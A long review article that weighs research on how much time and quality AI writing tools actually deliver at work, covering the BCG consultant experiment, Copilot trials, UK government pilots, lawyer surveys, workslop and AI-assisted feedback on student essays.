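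The narrowing probably happened because so many people handed in ChatGPT's work. In the group offered it, 33% said they submitted its first output unedited and 53% said they edited it. Those who edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text, and most for two minutes or less. Participants who edited for longer did not get higher grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders score raw ChatGPT output, which did as well as the documents from participants who used the tool.

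The gap in quality between documents narrowed, but the experiment provides no evidence that the writers' own abilities became more equal. Two people who submit text from the same model will get similar grades however well either of them writes.

### Consultants and a task beyond the model's abilities

The second experiment also tested what happens when a task is too hard for the model. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026), with results first released in 2023, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Each consultant did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts.

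About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They had 90 minutes for 18 tasks, including proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments, drafting a press release and writing an inspirational memo to employees. The researchers expected GPT-4 to do this work well.

The other half advised the chief executive of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

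| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks** | | | |
| Quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence score (out of 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 users did better work and finished about a quarter faster. Judging by average scores, quality improved by 30% to 34%, somewhat less than the figure of more than 40% that became well known in 2023.

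On the brand case, 84% of recommendations were correct without AI, compared with about 65% across the two AI groups. That is a difference of 19 percentage points, or about 22% of the rate without AI, although the abstract of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes AI users as 19% less likely to be right.

The prompting guide seems to have lowered accuracy further on the brand case. Consultants who received it were right 60% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had GPT-4 alone, although this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. On the shoe tasks, the guide led people to copy more of GPT-4's output. Copying helped when the output was good, but it may have hurt on the brand case.

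The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between what a model can and cannot do. Two tasks that seem equally difficult to a consultant can fall on opposite sides. The researchers deliberately designed one case to be misleading, so it cannot show how often consultants meet such cases at work. A current reasoning model given the same files might well notice what GPT-4 missed.

### Why persuasive errors are the main risk in consulting

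In the brand case, about 16 out of 100 consultants would recommend the wrong brand without AI, compared with about 35 with it. Graders generally thought the AI users' recommendations were more coherent, even the ones that named the wrong brand.

GPT-4 made the writing clearer but left the mistake in the analysis. Such a mistake can be hard for clients to catch, because they hire consultants for questions they cannot easily answer themselves. They can judge whether a report is clear and well argued, but they often cannot tell whether its conclusion is right. A partner reviewing a junior consultant's work in a hurry relies on many of the same signs.

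This kind of error is also harder to catch than an invented source in a consulting report, because somebody has to reread the interviews to discover that a recommendation ignores something on page four of one of them. Otherwise, the client may learn of the mistake only after investing in the wrong brand.

A commentary on the experiment from Harvard Business School advises firms to train people to exercise judgment instead of leaving it to AI. The results for the prompting guide suggest that teaching people to write better prompts is not enough. A more promising precaution is to have a second consultant reach a conclusion from the data before reading the draft, though this uses up some of the time saved.

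### ChatGPT and professional editors

People often ask ChatGPT to revise existing text, which neither of the 2023 experiments focused on. In *Can ChatGPT Do the Same?*, Janssen, Raven and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's revisions with those of three professional editors from a Dutch agency, each with more than 20 years' experience. ChatGPT and the editors revised the same four business letters and emails, each 13 to 29 sentences long. The researchers recorded the editors' screens and interviewed them about their choices.

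ChatGPT revised each letter with three different prompts in late 2023 and early 2024. The simple prompt was to produce a reader-friendly text, and the B1 prompt was to produce one at level B1, a European standard for intermediate language learners. The process prompt listed eight steps based on how the editors had worked, from finding the letter's problems to a final check.

In one letter from the study, an occupational health company told an employer how to claim benefits for a pregnant employee. An editor called Ann moved the letter's purpose to the opening, shortened sentences and added headings phrased as questions. She also explained that the leave gets longer if the baby arrives late.

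With the simple prompt, ChatGPT began by congratulating the employer on the "upcoming expansion of your team". It made the rule on when sick days count against maternity leave unclear. It also turned a clear two-week window for applications into a contradictory instruction to apply no later than four weeks, but no later than two weeks, before the leave. With the process prompt, it misstated who pays benefits to whom.

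To rate the results, the researchers used LiNT, a program that measures the readability of Dutch texts, and read the letters for errors themselves.

| Version | Average clause length | Average sentence length | Errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 9.9 | 12.4 | Not assessed |
| Editors | 8.5 | 10.8 | None |
| ChatGPT, simple prompt | 10.4 | 13.5 | Yes |
| ChatGPT, B1 prompt | 7.2 | 11.5 | None |
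| ChatGPT, process prompt | 8.2 | 12.4 | Yes |

By these measures, the B1 prompt matched the editors, while the simple prompt produced letters that were slightly harder to read than the originals. Janssen and colleagues suggest that B1 worked best because it gave ChatGPT one well-defined goal, to simplify the language and keep the meaning. An open-ended request makes a model more likely to change the tone and content as well. The long process prompt included the B1 instruction, but only after several other steps that could introduce errors.

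The comparison covers only four letters, with one attempt per prompt, and no employers or other intended readers rated the results. The researchers knew who had written each version and may have been lenient with the editors. Ann's letter leaves out the original's advice to agree on a return date and contract hours, which ChatGPT kept. It also drops the statement that an employee's early absence must result from pregnancy-related complaints. The researchers still count the editors' versions as free of errors. Blind grading might have produced a closer result, although the congratulations would still have been a mistake.

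### Newer models and the limits of human editing

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a later experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, recruited mostly through Prolific. Each was randomly assigned one of 13 AI models or no AI. The tasks, which included revising a report on a company's expansion, evaluating vendor contracts and making slides, took an average of 26 minutes. Participants earned $15, plus another $15 if experienced professionals in their field rated the work at least 5 out of 7.

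With AI, the average grade rose from 3.32 to 3.91. Participants also earned 81% more base pay per minute, mainly because they finished sooner. The gains were larger on analysis and writing than on tasks that required several steps in other software. But participants could use the models only through a basic chat window, so the results probably understate what current agents can do in a spreadsheet or slide deck.

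Merali also estimates that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. The calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so some of the 8% may come from having any model at all. The gain from replacing last year's model with this year's could therefore be smaller.

Merali also had graders score the quality of answers that the models gave to the analysis and writing tasks without human help. Larger models did better, and the best averaged over 6 out of 7. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so they improved the answers of weak models, which scored around 3.5 alone, and made the answers of strong models worse.

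Merali interprets this as people settling for a fixed standard of work, but the bonus gives some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. An average of 4.35 is below the bonus threshold of 5, so many participants with a top model could have doubled their pay by submitting its answer unchanged. It seems more likely that they could not tell its answer was better than their own version. They may also have given the model less information than the researchers did, or used it for only part of the task.

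Editing made little difference to grades in the 2023 ChatGPT experiment, but here, people with the best models appear to have made the text worse by editing it. Some law students in the 2025 Gemini trial had the opposite problem and let a model spoil their own strong drafts. It makes sense to change a model's sentence only for a reason one could explain to a colleague, such as a wrong fact or a tone that would annoy the client.

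Newer tools still perform unevenly across tasks. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tested three AI research agents on 70 consulting assignments of five types. The agent built on Claude averaged 65.0 on one type and 12.8 on another, while the one built on Gemini averaged 19.5 and 68.0 on the same two types. A firm that judged either agent by one of these types would have been badly misled about the other. Each type had only 8 to 18 assignments, though, and the third agent used OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since replaced.

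### Leveling and variety since 2023

In the BCG experiment, weaker consultants also gained more from AI on the tasks that suited GPT-4. Consultants in the bottom half on the practice task improved by 43% with AI, and those in the top half by 17%. Regression to the mean probably accounts for some of that difference if the gains are measured from the practice scores.

Later research suggests that AI narrows the gap between less-skilled and more-skilled workers on routine work, but not on all work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that less-skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, while more-skilled people tend to benefit more as tasks become complex and open-ended. This makes sense if well-defined tasks mainly require producing text, which the model can do for anyone. Open-ended tasks also require defining the problem and recognizing bad answers,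 and experience helps with both. The OECD's summary of experiments, *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025), also lists users' expertise and their ability to evaluate output among the factors that determine the gains.

The review draws heavily on experiments with older models, so it cannot show whether today's models narrow the gap between weak and strong writers as much. Merali's main results compare models and types of task, not strong and weak writers. If the best models now write better short documents than most professionals, submitting their output unchanged would narrow the gap even more than in 2023. But Merali's participants did not do this, and their own abilities may have limited the results.

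AI can also reduce variety, which makes a collection of documents worse even if each one is better. In the BCG experiment, the researchers compared consultants' proposals for new shoes using software that converts text into numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. The proposals from GPT-4 users were better on average but more alike. This matters little to a manager who needs one acceptable press release, but more to a client who asks five consultants for ideas and receives variations on the same three, or to a company whose competitors use the same model.

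Some evidence from outside business writing suggests that the problem remains in 2026. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a March 2026 experiment in which 644 native and non-native English speakers each wrote four metaphors under one of three writing conditions. Another 351 people rated the metaphors. The title states the conclusion that models do not reproduce the creativity a group gets from its members' differences. Writing metaphors rewards originality far more than writing a quarterly report does, so the size of the effect may be different in business writing.

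A better model will not necessarily produce more varied ideas, because it can give everyone who makes a similar request much the same excellent answer. Teams that need a range of ideas can have people list their own before anyone uses the tool.

### What a half-hour task leaves out

All of these experiments gave people most of the information they needed. The tasks in the ChatGPT experiment did not require knowledge of a particular customer or precise factual accuracy. Noy and Zhang explain that checking facts in open-ended research would have exceeded their budget for graders. They expected the time savings to be somewhat smaller in ordinary work because it requires fact-checking and context.

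In a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the group that had been offered ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. Users rated its usefulness in their jobs at 3.66 out of 5, down from 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of nonusers said it was not useful to them, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. Current tools can search a company's files and email, which should help a good deal, but they can't find what nobody wrote down, such as the fact that a client took offense at last year's price increase.

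Knowing the client also helps a writer decide whether to send a document at all. Hank, one of the Dutch editors, said that in real life he would ask the health company, "Should you send this letter?" Graders in these experiments could not give participants credit for suggesting a phone call instead.

Business writing also tends to continue after the first message. Suppose a manager uses a model to write a tactful refusal to a supplier, and the draft adds that the company "would welcome a revised proposal in the spring". A grader may like the sentence, but when the supplier sends a proposal in April, the manager has to honor an invitation they barely noticed. None of these experiments counts the time that the manager and the supplier's staff spend on that second exchange. Merali's tasks took at most about an hour, while many corporate projects last for days or weeks.

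Participants also had little at stake beyond their pay, which depended on a grade. Nobody lost a client or had to defend a recommendation six months later, so they risked little by submitting text they had hardly read. As in law, professionals responsible for the result would probably check more and save less time, though their work might be better. They might also be more inclined to change a model draft that was already good.

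A one-off task also cannot show how years of delegating affect a writer. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 people who write for a living. Those who saw AI mainly as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, while those who saw it as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills. People who felt both strongly reported high productivity and high skill maintenance. The survey measured attitudes and habits at one point in time, so it cannot show that collaborating with AI causes skills to decline. Trials of Microsoft Copilot inside companies cover longer periods and real correspondence.

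## Time saved in real workplaces: trials, records and surveys

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe, Nicole Immorlica and Christopher Stanton, reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the email, word-processing and meeting software that workers already used. The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024 and covered 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. The firms gave a randomly chosen half of these workers access to Copilot for six months. The paper compares them with the other half, using Microsoft's records of their activity in its software.

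Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. In the latest version of the paper, people offered Copilot spent about 1.4 hours (12%) less. They replied to roughly as many email conversations as before. The researchers found no significant change in the time people spent in meetings or writing documents, or in how many meetings they attended or documents they finished.

An hour and a half a week is a useful saving, but it is proportionally much smaller than the saving of over a third in the ChatGPT writing experiment. Copilot users had to work out for themselves which parts of their job it could help with, while participants in the experiment were given one short task that suited the tool. Many Copilot users used it only occasionally, and the average worker with a license used it in 41% of weeks.

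### Why the estimate for users changed

The 1.4 hours is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who had a license and ignored it. About 80% of those with a license used Copilot in the second half of the trial, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough effect among users:

1.4 hours ÷ 0.80 = 1.75 hours a week

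Dillon and colleagues give a slightly higher figure of about two hours, or 17%. The simple division gives a lower figure because it assumes that nobody in the control group used Copilot, when some of them did get licenses. If 10% of the control group had used it, the difference in use would be 0.70, and 1.4 ÷ 0.70 is two hours. The 10% is a guess, but a number of that size would explain the gap.

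Readers may also find quite different figures from the same trial. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe and two other Microsoft researchers, reports early results, and the main paper's estimates changed after its May 2025 draft.

| Version | What it measured | Who counted as a user | Everyone offered Copilot | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early results, April 2025 | Time reading email | Weekly users | 12 minutes less (7%) | 30 minutes less (18%) |
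| Main paper, May 2025 draft | All time on email | Used it in at least half the weeks | 1.3 hours less (11%) | 3.6 hours less (31%) |
| Main paper, latest version | All time on email | Used it in the second half of the trial | 1.4 hours less (12%) | 2 hours less (17%) |

The effect of offering Copilot barely changed between the two versions of the main paper, but the effect among users fell by almost half, probably because the definition of a user changed. In the May draft, email time fell by a total of 129 hours a week for every 100 people offered a license. The researchers attributed all of that to the roughly 36 extra people who became regular users, or 3.6 hours each. But someone who opened Copilot every third week presumably saved a little time too, and those savings were wrongly attributed to the regular users. The broader definition in the latest version largely avoids this problem,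 so its figure of two hours a week is the better one to quote.

### What counts as time on email

The software started a session when a worker opened an email and continued it as long as they opened another within 15 minutes, so it could not tell whether they were reading. It would record about an hour on email for someone who glanced at a new message every ten minutes between nine and ten o'clock, compared with perhaps five minutes if they read the same six messages in one go at ten.

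Two calculations suggest that these gaps matter. The average worker replied to about 13.6 conversations a week, so 11.7 hours of email comes to 52 minutes per conversation answered, which seems too long for reading and typing alone. And if 12 minutes was 7% of the time people spent reading email, as the early results imply, they read email for just under three hours a week. Writing replies must take up some of the remaining nine hours, but interruptions probably take up a good deal too.

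Some of the measured saving may therefore come from people checking email less often. Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot users grouped their email into fewer blocks. In the latest version of the paper, users also gained about 1.5 hours a week of "focus time", defined as stretches of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email activity. Fewer interruptions are a benefit in themselves, but the records cannot show whether users spent that time concentrating.

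A bigger limitation for studying delegated writing is that the researchers never saw the content of any email. Copilot could draft replies, summarize long threads and pick out messages that needed an answer. The fall in reading time suggests that summaries produced part of the saving, perhaps most of it. Nobody knows how many of the emails sent during the trial Copilot had drafted, or whether those emails were good.

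### Why meetings and documents hardly changed

People used Copilot most often in video meetings, where it can transcribe the discussion and list follow-up tasks, but they spent as long in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues think this is because workers can change how they handle their own inbox but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Typically only one of a worker's close colleagues also had Copilot.

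Better notes may also have made meetings more useful, so people had no wish to cut them. The researchers found few signs that people were using meetings differently. In the May draft, they also compared workers with more and fewer licensed colleagues and found no clear differences. But even in the teams with more licenses, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so the comparison is a weak test of what happens when a whole department has it.

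The results for documents are less precise because over half of the participants did not regularly use Word. In the May draft, people who were offered Copilot finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 42 hours sooner; these usually took 12 days. Documents they wrote alone took as long as usual. These figures measure the time from creating a file to finishing it, including nights, so they are a poor measure of hours worked. For example, a report may be finished two days sooner because a colleague's comments were easier to follow, even if everyone spent as long working on it.

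Use also varied widely between firms. Workers with licenses used Copilot in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their industry or their previous habits with email, meetings and documents. Training and managers' attitudes may explain these differences, but the researchers had no data on either.

Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, and three of the four researchers worked for the company. Dillon and colleagues state that Microsoft reviewed the paper for privacy concerns and that the researchers had full discretion over the results. The results are somewhat reassuring, since a company hoping to sell Copilot would not choose to report that its most popular use had no effect on meeting time, or to cut its best figure from 3.6 hours to two. The choice of firms is more of a concern, because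 they had all volunteered to try the product early, and the workers they put forward may have been unusually keen or well suited to it.

### British government trials

The British government gave Copilot to far more people but measured the results less rigorously. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* describes a trial with 20,000 employees across 12 organizations, including the tax authority and the Home Office. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* reports that users said they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which the government presented as around two weeks of work a year.

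In *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, the Department for Work and Pensions evaluated its own six-month trial with 3,549 staff, using surveys of 1,716 people with Copilot and 2,535 without. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) notes that the estimated saving was 19 minutes a day and that 73% of users reported better work. Having a comparison group is better than asking only users, but Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* lists serious limitations: the department did not allocate licenses at random, relied on what people said about their own work, and had no data from before the trial.

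The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at what staff achieved with the time they saved. It gave out 1,000 Copilot licenses, mostly to volunteers but 30% to randomly selected staff, and about 300 people agreed to let the department analyze their data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. The department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), was partly meant to identify which staff would benefit most. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that most users saved some time, with the largest savings on written work, but the evaluators found no evidence of higher productivity.

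Some tasks took longer with Copilot. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that scheduling took users about 35 minutes more and making images about 30 minutes more. The extra time on images may reflect new work rather than slower work, because someone who illustrates a slide with Copilot might otherwise have left it plain. The images may or may not have been worth that time.

The evaluators also interviewed colleagues outside the pilot, who had noticed no change in the users' output. A few minutes saved each day would be hard for colleagues to notice, though, and a three-month pilot leaves little time to reorganize work. Non-native English speakers in the pilot also said that Copilot helped them communicate and feel more confident about their careers, which matters to them even if their department handles no more cases.

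The self-reported savings are fairly close to the measured ones. Twenty-six minutes a day is a little over two hours in a five-day week, and 19 minutes is about an hour and a half. But civil servants were estimating savings across all their work, while the two hours in the Microsoft trial came from email alone. The important disagreement is over what such savings lead to. Twenty-six minutes a day across 20,000 people adds up to an enormous total, but the Department for Business and Trade looked for extra work done in the time saved and could not find any.

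### Danish and American employment records

If AI saved large amounts of working time, the savings might eventually appear in official records of pay and hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for such effects in Denmark in their 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful, including lawyers, journalists, marketers, office clerks and teachers. They then linked the answers to administrative records of each worker's pay and hours.

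Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, or a little over an hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week. The records showed no effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than a percent or two.

These findings are compatible, because a salaried employee who finishes the week's letters an hour early still gets paid for 37 hours. Hours would fall only if employers shortened contracts or stopped paying overtime, and pay would rise only if employers noticed the extra output and paid more for it. Neither tends to happen within two years. The study is good evidence against big early changes in the labor market, but it cannot show whether people finished their writing faster.

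Humlum and Vestergaard also found that chatbots had created new tasks for around 8% of workers, including some who did not use them. For example, some teachers now check homework for signs of ChatGPT. People who save time by using a chatbot don't count the time these tasks take others.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data from the first half of 2026, compares American occupations in which exposure to AI rose a lot with others that had similar workforces but a smaller rise. Over three years, average weekly hours in the more exposed occupations went up by about 12 minutes and hourly earnings by about 2%. The researchers trace these changes to who holds the jobs and to the mix of part-time and full-time positions, not to individual workers putting in longer hours or getting raises. They found no significant change in employment or unemployment.

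Hours rose only slightly, but we would expect them to fall if workers were using AI to go home early. Totals move so little partly because many people in exposed jobs still don't use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe its use at work as widespread but shallow. People use it in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it.

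### Savings reported by lawyers

Lawyers have no equivalent of the Microsoft trial. The closest is Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim's field study, *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2024), which gave 91 people at legal aid organizations access to paid AI tools for up to two months. These organizations represent clients who cannot afford a lawyer. Participants used the tools in their real work, including to summarize documents, translate legal language into plain English and write first drafts. About 90% said the tools had made them more productive to some degree, and 75% planned to keep using them.

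Everyone in the pilot had the AI tools, so there was no comparison group working without them. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to receive extra support, with office hours and examples of how colleagues used AI, and those participants reported better results. This is the most useful finding for a manager because it comes from a randomized comparison, and it fits the large differences between firms in the Copilot trial. However, the results are self-reported, and people who received personal help may give more favorable answers.

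Surveys of practicing lawyers give larger estimates of time saved. In the 2025 survey by 8am (then called AffiniPay), 65% of lawyers and staff who used AI said it saved them one to five hours a week. Another 12% said six to ten hours, and 7% said 11 or more. The average is about 3.7 hours a week if we count the first two ranges at their midpoints, the last as 11 hours and the remaining users as zero.

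| Group | How researchers got the figure | Hours saved a week |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers offered Copilot | Software records, email only | 1.4 |
| Office workers who used Copilot | Software records, email only | 2 |
| Danish chatbot users | Own estimates | About 1 |
| British civil servants, 12 organizations | Own estimates | About 2.2 |
| Department for Work and Pensions staff | Survey comparison with nonusers | About 1.6 |
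| Legal AI users in 8am's 2025 survey | Own estimates | About 3.7 |

Lawyers may save more time than other office workers because they write more. In the 2024 trial with law students, AI cut the time for most tasks by 12% to 37%. If a lawyer typically saves 20%, they would need 18.5 hours of suitable drafting and analysis a week to save 3.7 hours. That is believable for a junior associate who writes most of the day, but much less so for a partner who spends the week on calls. The 3.7-hour figure probably overstates a real saving.

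Surveys can overstate the time AI saves for several reasons. A lawyer has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and can easily remember the letter that took two minutes and forget the one that needed three attempts. Questions about hours saved often give people no way to report hours lost. Many people probably count only the time until the draft appeared, not the time they spent correcting it. Enthusiasts are also more likely to answer these surveys.

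The software records have the opposite weakness, because they capture email, Word and meetings but miss time that a lawyer saves in a research database or a contract review tool. They also come from a 2023 and 2024 version of Copilot that acted only when people gave it instructions. Current tools may well save more, and the gap between the table's first row and its last partly reflects differences between products. Still, lawyers do not seem very impressed by the results so far. The title of Bloomberg Law's report on its 2026 survey includes the words "efficiency gains lag".

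### Where the saved time goes

Writers use some of the saved time to instruct the model and check what it produces. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, nearly a third of staff said that presentations and code reviews needed more checking when they used Copilot, according to TechRepublic. If a model drafts a legal memo with ten citations and a lawyer takes three minutes to open each case and read the relevant passage, checking takes half an hour. A lawyer who found the cases personally would have already read those passages during the research.

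People may also write more when writing takes less time. Suppose a careful reply used to take a manager ten minutes and now takes four. If the manager sends twice as many, they save only two minutes for each reply they would have written before, and their colleagues have twice as much to read. In the Copilot trial, people answered about as many conversations as before, but the records do not show whether their replies got longer.

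Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley did find that work expanded at one technology company, where they followed about 200 employees for eight months. The employees' work became more demanding, according to Hamilton's summary in *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time*. They took on a wider range of tasks, did more of them at once and moved into work outside their original roles. The study covered only one company, so it cannot show how common this is, and it had no comparison group of employees without AI. But such expansion is plausible in an office where a marketer can now draft a contract and send it to the legal department for correction.

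Other workers use the saved time for themselves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) divides the working day into active work and leisure on the job, such as chatting or reading the news. Among AI users, the share of working time spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. The researchers argue that this is a sensible response when an employer expects a fixed amount of output. The worker is better off, but productivity figures don't capture the benefit. Copilot users also spent about 15 minutes less per week in work applications outside regular hours.

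Even when a writer gains usable time, the organization may see no benefit. An associate who finishes a memo at three o'clock instead of five has two hours for other work, but the client gets the advice no sooner if the partner reads the memo the next morning. The client benefits only if the partner reads it earlier or the firm charges less.

### Workslop and the reader's time

AI-generated text can create extra work for readers, which a study of writers will miss. The best-known attempt to measure this work is a survey by BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Harvard Business Review published the results in September 2025 as "AI-Generated 'Workslop' Is Destroying Productivity". Workslop is AI-made work that looks finished but that the recipient has to repair or decipher, such as a five-page summary that leaves out what the sender wants.

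Of the 1,150 full-time American desk workers surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. They estimated that each case had taken them nearly two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected worker, and at more than $9 million a year for an organization with 10,000 employees. The larger number is simply the smaller one scaled up, using a slightly more exact 41% for the share affected:

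10,000 employees × 41% × $186 × 12 months ≈ $9.2 million

The $9 million estimate depends on how well people can remember and price the time they lost. Recipients also had to guess that AI had produced the work, and an annoyed reader may blame AI for a report that a colleague wrote badly unaided. The survey did not measure how much time people lose to bad reports that nobody suspects of being AI-written, though such reports were common in offices before 2022. Without that comparison, the figure estimates the cost of poor work that readers attribute to AI, but doesn't show how much AI added to the cost of poor work overall.

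Critics also objected to the survey's source. David Gerard, who writes the technology site Pivot to AI, thought the study was bad but the word "workslop" was excellent, and pointed out that BetterUp sells services to worried employers. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the headline figure, as Microsoft's is for the Copilot trial. But the Copilot trial, unlike the workslop survey, had random assignment and software records to guard against bias.

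The Copilot trial also provides some evidence in the other direction, since Dillon and colleagues found no negative spillovers on the close coworkers of people with Copilot. If two-hour repairs had been common, those coworkers might have spent longer on email or documents. But Copilot use in Word was low, and typical teams had only a couple of people with licenses, so there may have been too little AI-written material to cause trouble. Workslop clearly exists, and many people say they have received it, but it is still unknown how much time the average office loses to it.

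### A worked example: the 60-minute memo

This example uses invented numbers to show how these losses of time combine. Suppose a manager takes 60 minutes to write a memo unaided and 25 minutes with AI, including prompting and checking. The AI version is wordier and vaguer about what its three readers should do, so each spends five minutes longer on it. Using AI also adds a 1% chance of a serious mistake, such as sending a customer the wrong price, that takes ten hours (600 minutes) to fix.

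| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Writer's saving (60 − 25) | 35 |
| Extra reading time (3 × 5) | −15 |
| Expected cost of a serious error (1% × 600) | −6 |
| **Net saving for the organization** | **14** |

The manager would truthfully report saving 35 minutes, and software that timed only the manager would record the same figure, but the organization saves only 14 minutes. If the memo goes to 12 people instead of three, the extra reading takes an hour, and the organization loses 31 minutes while the manager still saves 35. If AI instead makes the memo clearer and each of the three readers finishes two minutes sooner, the organization saves a net 35 minutes.

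The error is the hardest part to judge from experience because it is rare. In 99 cases out of 100, the organization saves 20 minutes, and in the other it loses 580. A manager who writes five memos a week has about a 60% chance of seeing no serious errors in ten weeks, and could reasonably conclude by then that checking is a waste of time.

Whether they are right depends on how long an error would take to repair. If the memo is legal advice and a mistake would take 100 hours to repair, a 1% risk adds 60 minutes on average, and using AI loses 40 minutes overall. Ten more minutes of checking that cut the risk to 0.1% would turn that loss into a gain of four minutes. In the original example, with a ten-hour repair, the same extra checking would save only about five minutes of expected repair time.

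## Teachers' feedback and messages to families

A colleague who receives a memo mostly needs it to be clear and correct. Students need the same from a teacher's comments on an essay, but they also take the comments as evidence that the teacher read it. A comment like "Try to give more examples" doesn't show this, because it is sound advice for most essays. Similarly, if a teacher writes that a child has seemed quieter this month, the parents assume that the teacher noticed the change.

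Students also often revise their work after reading the comments, so researchers can measure how delegated writing affects its readers, which the experiments on business documents did not measure.

### Lesson preparation in England

In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in English schools, summarizes a trial it co-funded. The trial measured how long teachers spent preparing lessons, but not how long they spent on feedback or correspondence.

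*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 259 science teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds at 68 schools. The researchers randomly chose half the schools to use ChatGPT, with an online guide, and asked teachers at the others to avoid generative AI. The trial ran for ten weeks in summer 2024, and teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly diary.

In the last five weeks, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 82 for the others, a saving of 25 minutes, or 31%. A panel of science teachers blind-ranked samples of the lesson materials, and the researchers found no difference in quality. This check is fairly weak because, as Poet and Aston acknowledge in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, teachers sent in fewer materials than the researchers had hoped for and chose which ones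 to send.

The saving of 25 minutes a week is surprisingly large, given that teachers typically used ChatGPT for only about a third of the lessons. If every lesson took equally long to prepare, that third would normally take about 27 minutes a week, leaving only about two minutes after the saving. More likely, teachers used ChatGPT for the lessons that needed the most new material, since many science departments already have slides for the rest. The diaries may also overstate the difference, because teachers knew which group they were in.

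The result is weak evidence about comments or letters home, because a quiz question is equally useful whoever wrote it, and pupils don't expect a worksheet to show that the teacher knows them. Poet and Aston advise against using ChatGPT for reports on pupils at all, because teachers should not enter pupils' personal details.

### AI-assisted comments on student work

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course at a large American university. Each student drafted two essays, received a teaching assistant's comments on both drafts, and revised the essays. For one essay, a language model also suggested comments to the teaching assistant, one for each item on the marking rubric, a list of points that a good essay should cover. The teaching assistants could use, edit or ignore these suggestions.

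One pair of comments addressed two students who had confused a fall in demand with a fall in the quantity demanded. The assistant working alone only stated the correct answer. The AI-assisted comment asked the student to explain the difference and suggested drawing a graph.

| Measure | Assistant alone | Assistant with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words of feedback per essay | 157 | 286 |
| Accurate comments | 96.0% | 97.6% |
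| Comments with a clear next step | 76% | 89% |
| Comments with a supportive tone | 81% | 97% |
| Average score, first draft | 50% | 47% |
| Average score, revised draft | 67% | 69% |

After accounting for the quality of the first drafts, Lu and colleagues estimate that AI suggestions raised the score of the revised draft by five percentage points, or about two more rubric items. The teaching assistants took about as long with the suggestions as without them. They overruled 11% of the model's judgments on whether an essay covered a point, so they were checking its work.

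The researchers may have overestimated how much the essays improved, because they scored both drafts with the same GPT-4o process that produced the suggested comments. If the model wrongly marked an essay as missing a point, it could suggest a comment asking for that point. A student who then added it would get a higher score, even though the first draft had already made the point. The assistants would have stopped some of these errors, but others could have got through, since the model matched only 85% of a human expert's judgments on 60 of the essays.

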